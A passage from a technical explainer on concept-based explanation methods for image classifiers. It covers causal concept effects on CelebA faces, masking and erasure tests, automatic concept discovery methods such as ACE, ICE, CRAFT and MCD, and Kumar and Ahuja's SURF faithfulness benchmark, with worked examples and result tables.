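where p is the probability of the class. If hiding the yellow beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.9 to 0.6, then w is 0.33. This comes closer than TCAV to the claim people want to make, because it concerns a concept that is present in one picture and what happens without it. Yet blanking out the beak removes its colour, its shape and everything else in that region. The drop shows that the region mattered, and the name "yellow beak" still comes from the explanation's vocabulary.

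That vocabulary can also hide a network's reliance on the background. A language model asked to describe a waterbird will mention its bill and feathers, and the coverage test favours attributes on the bird itself. If a network relies on the water behind the bird, its explanation would still list bird parts. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. But it may remove them from the explanation while leaving them in the network, which would make the explanation worse.

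In a user study of how recognisable the concepts are, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to the correct explanation 72 percent of the time with ConEx and 58 percent of the time with an older automatic method. A harder test used FunnyBirds, artificial birds whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails researchers can remove one at a time. It compared the importance an explanation assigned to each part with how much the logit fell when that part was removed. ConEx had the highest correctness score, 0.64, and the strongest rival scored 0.61. But 0.5 on this scale means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between a part's assigned importance and the effect of removing it.

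## Faces: changing a concept to see whether the decision changes

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "gray hair". Researchers often train a network to predict one of these attributes and then ask which of the others it relies on. This is hard to determine because many of the attributes often occur together. But software can now edit a single attribute of a face, so researchers can change that concept and see whether the network's decision changes.

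### Smiles and make-up

Suppose a network rates faces as attractive with probability 0.9 if they wear make-up and 0.3 if they don't, and ignores smiles completely. In the photographs, 80 percent of smiling faces wear make-up, but only 20 percent of the others do. The network's average outputs are then

smiling: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

not smiling: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Smiling faces score 0.36 higher on average, although the smile has no influence on the score. A second network that ignores make-up and outputs 0.78 for a smile and 0.42 otherwise would have the same two averages, so we can't use the correlation between smiles and scores to tell the networks apart. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

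One remedy is to compare smiling and unsmiling faces that all wear make-up, though they may still differ in age, hair, lighting or something nobody labelled. An intervention avoids this because the researcher removes the smile from each photograph, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the network again. The first network's output stays the same, and the second's falls by 0.36.

### The causal concept effect

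Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this test into a measure. The causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and E is the average over images. The word "do" means that the researcher sets the concept to present or absent, instead of selecting pictures that happen to have it or lack it. Without "do", the formula gives the misleading 0.36.

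Because the effect is an average, opposite influences can cancel. If glasses raise the score by 0.4 in half the faces and lower it by 0.4 in the rest, the effect is zero even though the network responds to glasses in every picture. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail for concepts that exclude each other. For example, making a person's black hair entirely blond also removes the concept "black hair".

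Nobody can photograph the same person at the same instant with and without a smile, so the researchers generated the pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder. One half of this network compresses a picture into a short code, and the other half draws a picture from a code and a set of labels. To estimate a concept's effect, they sampled a random code and generated two pictures from it, changing only the label for that concept. They could also encode a real photograph and redraw it with that label flipped. One classifier, trained on data in which 95 percent of women and 5 percent of men wore glasses, gave a face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman. Redrawing the face without glasses lowered the probability to 0.40.

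### Bars, bathrooms and blond hair

Goyal and colleagues tested whether generated pairs give the right answer by making pictures in which they could change the concept exactly. In one set, the network classified bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, it classified scenes as bathrooms or showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class.

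| Pictures | Concept present in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Correlation alone | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In every row, the generated pairs give an estimate close to the true effect, while correlation overstates it. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, because its score doesn't measure the size of an effect. Still, its score of 0.76 suggests that colour affected the network's decisions, when the true effect was zero. In another run, where colour matched class 90 percent of the time, TCAV gave a score of 1.0 and the true effect was again zero.

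Redrawing existing pictures was less accurate, giving 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the bars and 0.35 instead of 0.69 for the rooms. This is a drawback for explaining a particular photograph, because random codes can only provide an average.

Real faces offer no exact answer to compare with, so Goyal and colleagues used a separate image editor, StarGAN, as the reference. They trained networks to tell women from men on subsets of CelebA with different shares of blond women and men. When 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men were blond, the estimated effect of blond hair was 0.52 with StarGAN and 0.59 and 0.51 with the two autoencoder methods. With shares of 60 and 40 percent, all three estimates were about 0.05. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison would not have revealed a shared error, such as StarGAN and the autoencoder methods all adding make-up along with the blond hair.

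### How often a change would flip the label

A concept can shift the score without ever changing the decision. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, therefore score a concept by its probability of sufficiency. For grey hair and a classifier of age, this is

P(label becomes "old" if hair is set to grey | label is "young", hair is not grey)

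A ResNet-50 was trained to classify CelebA faces as young or old, and the faces were then edited with StarGAN. Among faces the network had classified as young, turning the hair grey changed the label in 31.8 percent of cases. Adding glasses changed it in 0.2 percent, and removing make-up almost never did. Grey hair changed the label for 58 percent of the men and 18 percent of the women, a difference that a single score for the whole class would not show.

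A second network, trained to predict the label "attractive", shows how much this measure can differ from TCAV. For women the network had rated unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, the highest of any change tested. Yet adding arched eyebrows to the young women in this group who lacked them changed the label for only 3.4 percent. Removing a big nose changed it for 57.4 percent of the young women who had one. The gap arises partly because TCAV fully counts even a small push toward "attractive", while sufficiency counts only edits that change the label. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction may also have picked up concepts that accompany arched eyebrows.

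The score for grey hair means that the network would have classified about a third of the faces it called young as old if they had had grey hair. The score doesn't show whether the network classified other faces as old because of their grey hair. Testing that requires removing the grey from faces already classified as old. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiency describes the changed outcome directly and the original one only indirectly.

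### What an edited face takes for granted

Besides the classifier, the framework has a generator, which turns a list of concepts into a picture, and a causal model, which describes how the concepts influence one another in the world. The causal model matters because changing one concept can change others. In the model for attractiveness, make-up also affects whether the nose looks pointy and the eyebrows look arched. When these effects were included, applying make-up changed the label to "attractive" for 41.0 percent of the young women whom the network had rated unattractive without it, compared with 35.3 percent when only make-up was changed.

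The right figure depends on the question. Testing whether the network responds to make-up itself requires holding the other concepts fixed. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect, because the effect of one concept alone depends on which others are on the list. If "young" is the only concept, its effect includes the whole influence of age. If wrinkles, grey hair and every other visible sign of age are listed separately, "young" has no effect of its own. This is a good argument for concepts like age, which are visible only through other features, but a weaker one for lipstick, which occupies its own pixels.

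Bjøru and colleagues are unusually open about what their scores assume:

- The vocabulary must include the concepts that matter, and these must be independent of everything left out.
- The causal model must be right. Theirs came partly from the data and partly from a language model that chose the direction of each influence, and it includes a debatable arrow from gender to smiling.
- The generator must change only what it is told to change. They checked this by looking at the pictures, and they concede that the poor quality of the grey-haired faces may have contributed to the result.
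- The labels must be fine enough. StarGAN knows only "young" and "old", so it may make someone who is nearly old look younger while it changes her hair.

They also trained the classifier and the generator on the same photographs. If two attributes nearly always occur together in those photographs, the generator may learn to draw both when given the name of one. The explanation would then fail to show that the classifier confuses the two, which is the kind of error it was meant to reveal.

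A network can follow a causal model closely without anyone noticing that the model is wrong. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, trained a system to explain emotions by facial muscle movements and to respond to interventions as a causal graph prescribed. Training raised the system's agreement with the graph from 0.50 to 0.84. But with a graph learned from data, its agreement with the muscles that were actually active stayed at 0.24, no better than without the training. With a verified graph, it rose to 0.59.

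### When no single concept is decisive

Changing one concept at a time can miss the reason for a decision altogether. Take an invented network that computes

old logit = 3 × grey hair + 2 × wrinkles + 1 × glasses − 2.5

and returns "old" when the result is above zero. A face with all three features can keep or lose each of them:

| Concepts kept | Logit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Grey hair, wrinkles, glasses | 3.5 | old |
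| Grey hair, wrinkles | 2.5 | old |
| Grey hair, glasses | 1.5 | old |
| Wrinkles, glasses | 0.5 | old |
| Grey hair | 0.5 | old |
| Wrinkles | −0.5 | young |
| Glasses | −1.5 | young |
| None | −2.5 | young |

Removing any one concept leaves the label unchanged, so testing concepts one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Canizales and colleagues instead look for sets of concepts. Their abductive explanations are minimal sets that are sufficient for the label "old", and there are two here: grey hair alone, and wrinkles with glasses. Their contrastive explanations are minimal sets whose removal changes the label, and there are also two: grey hair with wrinkles, and grey hair with glasses. Every contrastive set shares a concept with every abductive set, because otherwise removing it would leave a sufficient set in place. One of their search algorithms uses this relation to find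 both kinds of set together.

The example also shows what goes wrong if their assumption fails and restoring a concept turns the network away from its original answer. Suppose the face also wears make-up, which subtracts 2 from the logit. With every concept present, the logit is 1.5 and the label is still "old". Grey hair seems sufficient because it gives 0.5 alone, but it doesn't guarantee the label, because adding make-up lowers the logit to −1.5.

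Canizales and colleagues remove concepts from the network's activations, not from the picture. They take each concept's direction from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space, and translate between that space and the activations. They compare three ways of erasing a concept. Their own method sets the strength of the erased concepts to zero and holds the strengths of the others constant. With a single concept, this is a subtraction. If the activations are (4, 3) and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), the concept's strength is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 times the direction leaves (1.12, −0.84), where the concept's strength is zero. The second method, SPLiCE, rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions and drops the unwanted ones. The third, LEACE, uses examples to find the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from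 detecting the concept.

Their evaluation used everyday objects and satellite images, not faces, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. A picture could have hundreds or thousands of minimal sets. For each of the four groups of pictures they examined most closely, such as correctly classified cars, at least one erasure method could explain every picture with five sets or fewer. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more pictures than larger sets. The most frequent sets tended to recur when the researchers split a group at random and analysed the halves separately.

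Stable explanations can still be misnamed. When the network was CLIP itself, the most common explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal". CLIP may have used a real feature for which the vocabulary had no better word, or the directions taken from captions may not have matched what the words mean in pictures. The erasure test alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

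### Hiding the concept in the picture

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler intervention that needs only the classifier's outputs. To test whether a network relies on smiles to recognise men, the method uses a model similar to CLIP to find the 50 pictures that best match "smiling". It then covers the matching patches in each picture, typically about 7 percent of the image. The resulting drop in the probability of "male" is the concept's score for that picture.

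The researchers tested the method on three networks trained to predict "attractive" and "male" on CelebA. They ranked 26 concepts for each label and compared the ranking with a reference. The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. However, the reference also came from covering concepts and measuring the drop, though with outlines from an annotated dataset. This gives a method based on masking an obvious advantage.

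Tokas and colleagues anticipated this criticism and ran another experiment. They put a coloured block that revealed the class in some of the training pictures, varying the share from 0 to 100 percent. The more often the block appeared, the less a network needed the face, so scores for facial concepts should fall. On CelebA, the average score correlated at 0.85 with how well the networks performed without the block, while TCAV's correlation was 0.27 and not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the scores track how much a network relies on faces overall, but it doesn't show that they rank smiles, hair and glasses correctly.

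To penalise noisy results, the method divides each concept's average score by its standard deviation, so a small, consistent effect can rank above a much larger but more variable one. For example, a concept that lowers the probability by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, scores 2, while one that lowers it by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, scores only 1.

As with the beaks that ConEx blanks out, the score applies to the whole covered region, including any lipstick or moustache. The method also works only for concepts that can be covered in the picture, which excludes a person's age.

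### Edits that no photograph would produce

Every test in this case depends on an altered picture or altered activations, and the alteration may do more than the researcher intended. A black patch that hides a smile also adds something the network probably never saw on a mouth in training. Blurring looks more natural but leaves much of the colour in place. The subtraction above produced an activation of −0.84, which no photograph could cause in a layer that replaces negative results with zero. Canizales and colleagues had to drop SPLiCE for a network called VGG19 because rewriting the activations often changed the network's predictions even before anything had been erased.

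In all these cases the output changed, but the concept may not have been the cause. One way to check is to run controls. Goyal and colleagues propose estimating the effect of the class label, which should be large, and of a random dummy concept, which should be close to zero. On coloured digits, the estimated effect was 0.152 for the label, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy. They warn that failing these checks is a bad sign but that passing them proves little. The dummy was unrelated to everything else, so it couldn't be used to test whether the generator separates concepts that usually occur together. It also helps to compare two generated pictures rather than a generated picture and a photograph, because flaws common to both generated pictures largely cancel out.

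Another response is to use better image editors. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes 720 pairs of CelebA faces in which a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, changed the person's apparent sex. People then checked the pictures for unintended changes to other attributes, including blond and grey hair. Such checks can catch a visible side effect only if it is on the annotators' list. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that its edits of high-resolution faces preserve identity better than those of earlier methods and are easier to reverse.

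Realism alone doesn't solve the problem and may even undermine the test. To separate grey hair from wrinkles, a researcher needs grey-haired faces with smooth skin, which are rare in photographs. An image editor designed to produce typical faces will tend to add wrinkles along with the grey hair, because adding only the grey hair would produce an unusual face. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, describe a related trade-off between controlling the intended change faithfully and preserving the person's identity.

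The same tension affects edits to activations. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that the activations of natural inputs occupy only a small, structured part of the activation space, and that edits that leave this part damage other concepts. Its method finds the directions in which the nearest natural examples vary and erases the concept in small steps along only those directions. In tests that included all 40 CelebA attributes, this removed the target concept with less damage to others than comparable unrestricted edits. But if smiles and make-up vary together among the nearest examples, a step along a natural direction may change both. *MANCE* also measured what classifiers could still decode from the edited activations, not whether a decision depended on the concept.

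A researcher can take replacement activations from a real run of the network instead of inventing them. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a network on a picture and on a matched copy without the cue, such as a bird with and without its usual background. At one layer, they replace the activations in the cue's region with those from the copy, then run the remaining layers. The combination of replaced and original activations may still be new to the network.

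Their experiments also showed that editing only the cue's original location at a late layer can leave the decision unchanged even when the network relies heavily on the cue. Suppose the logit is 5 with the cue and 2 without it, so the cue contributes 3. Swapping the region at an early layer might lower the logit to 2.3, which removes 90 percent of the contribution. The same swap at a late layer might lower it only to 4.7, which removes 10 percent, because the earlier layers have already spread the cue's influence to other parts of the picture. Wang and Lu found this pattern across several datasets and types of network.

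## Everyday objects: concepts found automatically in a trained network

A test for stripes or smiles can only confirm or rule out a concept that someone thought to test. Other methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which people then name. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) fitted seven such methods to a ResNet-50 that recognises the everyday objects in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, with 95.6 percent accuracy. They checked whether the concepts each method found add up to the network's output, and concluded that none of the seven is faithful. That conclusion is partly right, but judging which part requires knowing what each method is meant to do.

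### Clustering pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automatic Concept-based Explanation (ACE). The method starts with about 50 pictures of one class and divides each at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the rest of the frame with a constant colour, and records the network's activations. The k-means algorithm then groups segments with similar activations, and ACE drops the outliers. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and ACE measures its importance by its TCAV score.

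For police vans, the most important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt hardly mattered. For basketball, the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Few users would have thought to test for jerseys, which is the best argument for searching for concepts automatically.

People find the clusters coherent. When asked to find the segment that didn't belong, thirty participants were right 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. People agreed less on what to call the clusters. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, an average of 56 percent chose the most common word or a synonym. If some people see a wheel and others a motorbike, the cluster alone doesn't show which of the two the network responds to.

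Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the network assigned more than 80 percent of these images to the right class. It classified patches of zebra skin as "zebra", for example, even without the animal's shape. This is fairly direct evidence that the network uses these concepts, but ACE doesn't measure how much each concept adds to a logit, and it assigns every segment to exactly one concept.

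### Splitting activations into parts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clusters with parts that can combine in any amount. Their method, ICE, and the later CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) presented in *CRAFT*, both rely on non-negative matrix factorisation. They collect the activations of many picture regions in a table A, with one row per region, and look for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

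A ≈ U Wᵀ

with the smallest possible sum of squared differences. Each row of Wᵀ is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one region.

Suppose a layer has three activations, and three regions of motorbike pictures produce (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 6, 3). Two directions account for all of them:

| Region | Amount of (2, 0, 1) | Amount of (0, 3, 1) | Activations |
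|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (4, 0, 2) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 3, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | (2, 6, 3) |

A person who looks at the regions with the largest amounts might call the directions "wheel" and "handlebar". Because amounts and directions can't be negative, the method can only add parts. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique, can also subtract them, so it might describe a wheel as a whole motorbike minus its seat. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PCA reproduced the network's outputs best, factorisation came close and clustering did worst. They preferred factorisation because people could interpret its concepts more easily.

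At the last layer, ICE calculates a concept's importance from the classifier's weights. If the "motorbike" logit has weights q = (2, 1, 1), one unit of wheel adds 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 5 to the logit, and one unit of handlebar adds 4. Region 3 has one unit of wheel and two of handlebar, so its total without the constant is 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 13, the same value the classifier computes from the region's vector (2, 6, 3).

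CRAFT differs from earlier methods in several ways. It uses square crops, which resemble the crops many networks are trained on, instead of segments on an artificial background. It selects pictures by the label the network gave them, so the selection includes pictures the network mislabeled. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factors their activations again at an earlier layer. When asked whether a crop fitted the original or the refined concept better, people chose the refined one about three quarters of the time.

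For importance, CRAFT uses the total Sobol index. It multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the head g many times, and computes the share of the output's variance that involves the concept, alone or in combination. In region 3, where the wheel contributes 5 and the handlebars 8, the indices are

wheel: 5² / (5² + 8²) = 0.28

handlebar: 8² / (5² + 8²) = 0.72

Unlike ICE's weights, these are shares of variance, so they have no sign and don't indicate the size of the logit. This becomes important in the benchmark.

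CRAFT can help explain a strange error. A ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and the two most influential concepts looked like dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when they clear snow. In one of three tests of usefulness, people had to predict whether a network would label an image "husky" or "wolf". Those who had seen CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who had seen none, compared with 1.34 times for the best heat map. With two species of fox, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were slightly less accurate than those who had seen none, with a ratio of 0.87.

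### Searching for a sufficient set

None of these methods tries to ensure that its concepts are enough to reproduce the decision. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, made this the goal of the search. Their completeness score is

(accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

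A small two-layer network is trained to turn the concept scores back into activations, which are passed to the original head g to obtain the accuracy from the concepts alone. The search adjusts the concept directions to raise this accuracy, while keeping each direction close to a coherent set of image patches and different from the others.

The importance measure ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a concept adds to the score over every possible order of adding the concepts. Suppose wheels alone reach a completeness of 0.6, handlebars alone 0.5 and both together 0.9. Wheels add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so they receive the average, 0.5. Handlebars receive 0.4, and the two shares add up to 0.9.

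Testing sets of concepts can reveal what testing them one at a time misses. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when an odd number of features is present. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, someone who knows all but one of them can only guess the model's answer, so the completeness is 0. Adding the last feature raises it to 1.

### Subspaces and a remainder

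A concept such as a wheel can vary in ways that one direction can't capture. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets each concept be a subspace, which spans as many directions as are needed to describe its cluster of activations. These subspaces can meet at any angle. When Vielhaben and colleagues forced them to be perpendicular, the method tended to find only one relevant concept per picture, which covered the whole object.

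MCD also accounts for what the concepts leave over. It writes the activations as a sum of one part per concept plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. Since the last layer is a weighted sum, the logit splits the same way. Take a new motorbike picture with activations (0.5, 5, 6). The closest combination of the two directions is again one wheel and two handlebars, or (2, 6, 3), which leaves a remainder of (−1.5, −1, 3). Applying the weights (2, 1, 1) to each part gives

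12 = 5 (wheel) + 8 (handlebars) − 1 (remainder)

Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation. The sum is exact for any choice of directions, including two random ones in place of the wheel and the handlebars, because the remainder is defined as whatever is missing. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. They have to be judged by how much of the logit ends up in the remainder.

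MCD's related completeness score is the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies within the concepts. For the motorbike weights, the score is 98.6 percent, but the remainder changes this logit by 1. In their main example, a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues stopped adding concepts at a score of 50 percent. The five concepts looked like windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The remainder covered mostly background and lowered the logit, which a reader couldn't tell from the five concepts alone.

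### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues describe all these methods in the same terms. An encoder E turns the activations a = h(x) into amounts of concepts, and a decoder D turns the amounts back into approximate activations, â = D(E(a)). Running the original head on â gives a reconstructed output, g(â). They then prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

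where each error is a root mean square over pictures. The reconstruction error is the distance between a and â. The fidelity error is the distance between the network's output g(a) and g(â). The completeness error is what would remain if one replaced g and D with the best possible rule for computing the output from the amounts.

The bound holds because decoding the amounts and applying g is one possible rule, so the best rule can't do worse. L is the most the head can magnify a change in its input, so an error of size r in the activations changes the output by at most L × r. For a weighted sum, L is the length of the weight vector. In the motorbike picture, L is √6, or about 2.45, and the remainder has length 3.5, so the logit could be off by as much as 8.6. It is off by only 1 because most of the remainder points in a direction that barely affects the logit.

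The bound is also loose for real networks. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding 5, 25 or 50 concepts in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At the last layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of what the bound allows. Replacing the original head with a newly trained one reduced the error by at most 9 percent, so most of the error came from information missing from the concepts.

Their other main result is that if decoding followed by the head is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the contributions of the concepts and the constant add up exactly to the reconstructed logit. In that case, adding a concept to an empty description, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its amount by the gradient all give the same contribution. ICE and MCD meet the affine condition at the last layer, and so does CRAFT if one computes contributions in one of these ways.

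However, the contributions add up to the reconstructed logit, which may differ from the network's. In the ResNet-50 tests, the sums matched the reconstructed logits to within 0.00002, but the reconstructed logits differed from the real ones by about 6. An accurate sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the contributions explain the network's actual prediction. If the decoder isn't affine, the contributions don't add up even to the reconstructed logit. With 50 concepts, the sum of contributions measured by removal differed from it by up to 4.5.

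### When the surrogate does the work

Kůr and colleagues' errors measure what a computer can recover from the concepts, but Kumar and Ahuja are interested in what a person can recover. Any claim that an explanation reproduces the classifier's output needs a surrogate, a rule that computes the output from the explanation, and they argue that earlier surrogates were too powerful. ICE's surrogate rebuilds all the activations and runs the original classifier on them, and ConceptSHAP's does the same with the help of a trained network of about a million weights. A reader who sees "wheel, handlebar" and their importances can't do either in her head, so a high score is little evidence of what she can recover from the explanation.

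Both surrogates also leave out the concepts' importances, so they can't detect wrong ones, and both evaluate the result on only one class per picture. Many other evaluations delete the most important concepts and measure the drop in accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja reject these because deletion can produce unrealistic inputs, which was also a problem with the edited faces.

Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies and adds. For class i, the surrogate's logit is

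ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ × pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the amount of the class's k-th concept in the picture and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation assigns to it. The last layer of the network has the same form, so a perfect explanation is possible.

SURF then computes two errors. One is the absolute difference between the network's and the surrogate's logits, averaged over all classes. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If the network gives two classes 90 and 10 percent and the surrogate gives them 60 and 40, this second error is 0.3. Kumar and Ahuja use both because probabilities mostly reflect the winning class, while an average over logits gives that class little weight.

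To check the measures themselves, they constructed explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect one used the classifier's own weights, split into a direction and an importance for each class. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally the directions too. Each cell gives how often the surrogate and the network chose the same class, followed by the probability error:

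| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE's | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate doesn't detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP does worse, rating a meaningless explanation far above a perfect one. Its trained part evidently learned to recover the classes from random directions, which explains the 97.6 percent. Its failure on the perfect explanation looks like a training problem, since the inputs there already determine every logit. Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly.

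### The benchmark

For the main comparison, each method found five concepts per class. Besides the methods already described, Kumar and Ahuja included CDISCO, which finds directions by another matrix factorisation, and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that works from image segments. They also included a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These are the results for the Caltech-101 network, from the lowest probability error to the highest, with the random explanation for comparison:

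| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| Random explanation | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 | 3.17 |
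| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.932 | 3.40 |

The rank correlation compares how the network and the surrogate order the classes. Four of the seven methods do no better than the random explanation when judged by logits.

The results vary considerably between networks. In the appendix of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, CRAFT's surrogate matches the top class 51.0 percent of the time for VGG11, an older network, and 8.4 percent for Inception V3. The sparse autoencoder has the lowest errors on both, but its probability error on VGG11 is still 0.567. On a network that predicts CelebA's face attributes, MCD matches 96.6 percent of the predictions and CRAFT matches 19.6 percent.

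### The right class with the wrong probabilities

In the table, CRAFT's surrogate picks the same class as the network 90.6 percent of the time, but its probability error is almost the same as with random directions and importances.

A surrogate can match the network's top class but give it a very different probability, because the top class only needs to have the largest logit, by any margin. Suppose the network gives "motorbike" a probability of 89 percent and each of the other 100 classes 0.11 percent, so the motorbike logit leads by about 6.7. A surrogate in which it leads by only 0.3 also ranks "motorbike" first. But with 101 classes, a lead of 0.3 yields a probability of just 1.3 percent, while each of the other classes gets almost 1 percent. The probability error is then 0.877.

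CRAFT's importances would produce outputs like this even if its concepts were perfect, because Kumar and Ahuja use the Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, as the weights α. In region 3 of the motorbike example, weights of 5 and 4 on the two concepts reproduce the logit of 13 exactly. With the Sobol indices as weights, the surrogate's logit is 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 2 = 1.72, even though the indices correctly show that the handlebars mattered more.

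The check with randomised explanations supports this reading. With the classifier's own directions and random importances, the surrogate matched the top class 97.5 percent of the time and had a probability error of 0.862. These results are close to CRAFT's, even though the directions in the check were certainly right. So we can't tell from the benchmark whether CRAFT found the wrong concepts or only described their importance on the wrong scale.

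### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Kumar and Ahuja define an explanation as faithful if the surrogate can use it to reproduce the network's output on every input, and their verdict follows from that definition. In the everyday sense, though, an explanation is unfaithful if it describes the network incorrectly, and a surrogate can fail to reproduce the output for other reasons.

One is that the explanation leaves something out. For the crane in the lake, the explanation correctly stated how the invented bird classifier used the red head and long beak, but it omitted the open water. SURF would record a logit error of 3, although every statement in the explanation is true. MCD's error also comes from omission. Kumar and Ahuja gave MCD weights taken from the real classifier and set the remainder to zero, so its average error of 2.60 is the average size of the remainder's contribution. The contributions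 MCD reports for its five concepts are real, but the set of concepts is badly incomplete.

Another reason is that SURF tests explanations outside the pictures they were made for. CRAFT's motorbike concepts come from pictures the network labelled "motorbike", and they weren't designed to explain the motorbike logit on a picture of a piano. But on each picture, 100 of the 101 logits belong to classes other than the predicted one. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main cause of the errors. It is reasonable to count these logits, because "motorbike because of the wheels" should also explain why the answer wasn't "car", and concepts that give both classes a high score don't. But someone who only wants to know what raised the motorbike logit doesn't need an explanation to do this. ConceptSHAP is at a disadvantage for a different reason, because it searches for a sufficient set of 100 concepts and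 the benchmark keeps only the top five for each class.

A low score therefore shows that the output doesn't follow from these five concepts and their importances, though the network may still have used them. To separate errors in the concepts from errors in their importances, one could repeat the benchmark with each method's importances replaced by the classifier's weights for that method's directions. Any remaining error would come from the concepts.

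A high score wouldn't show whether the network uses these concepts either, since a formula can match every output and still name the wrong feature, as "red head" did for the forest.

This doesn't justify the way people usually present these methods. A bar chart of concepts and their importances encourages readers to treat the bars as contributions to the answer, but doing so for CRAFT on this network gives nearly useless probabilities.

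### How many concepts, and at which layer

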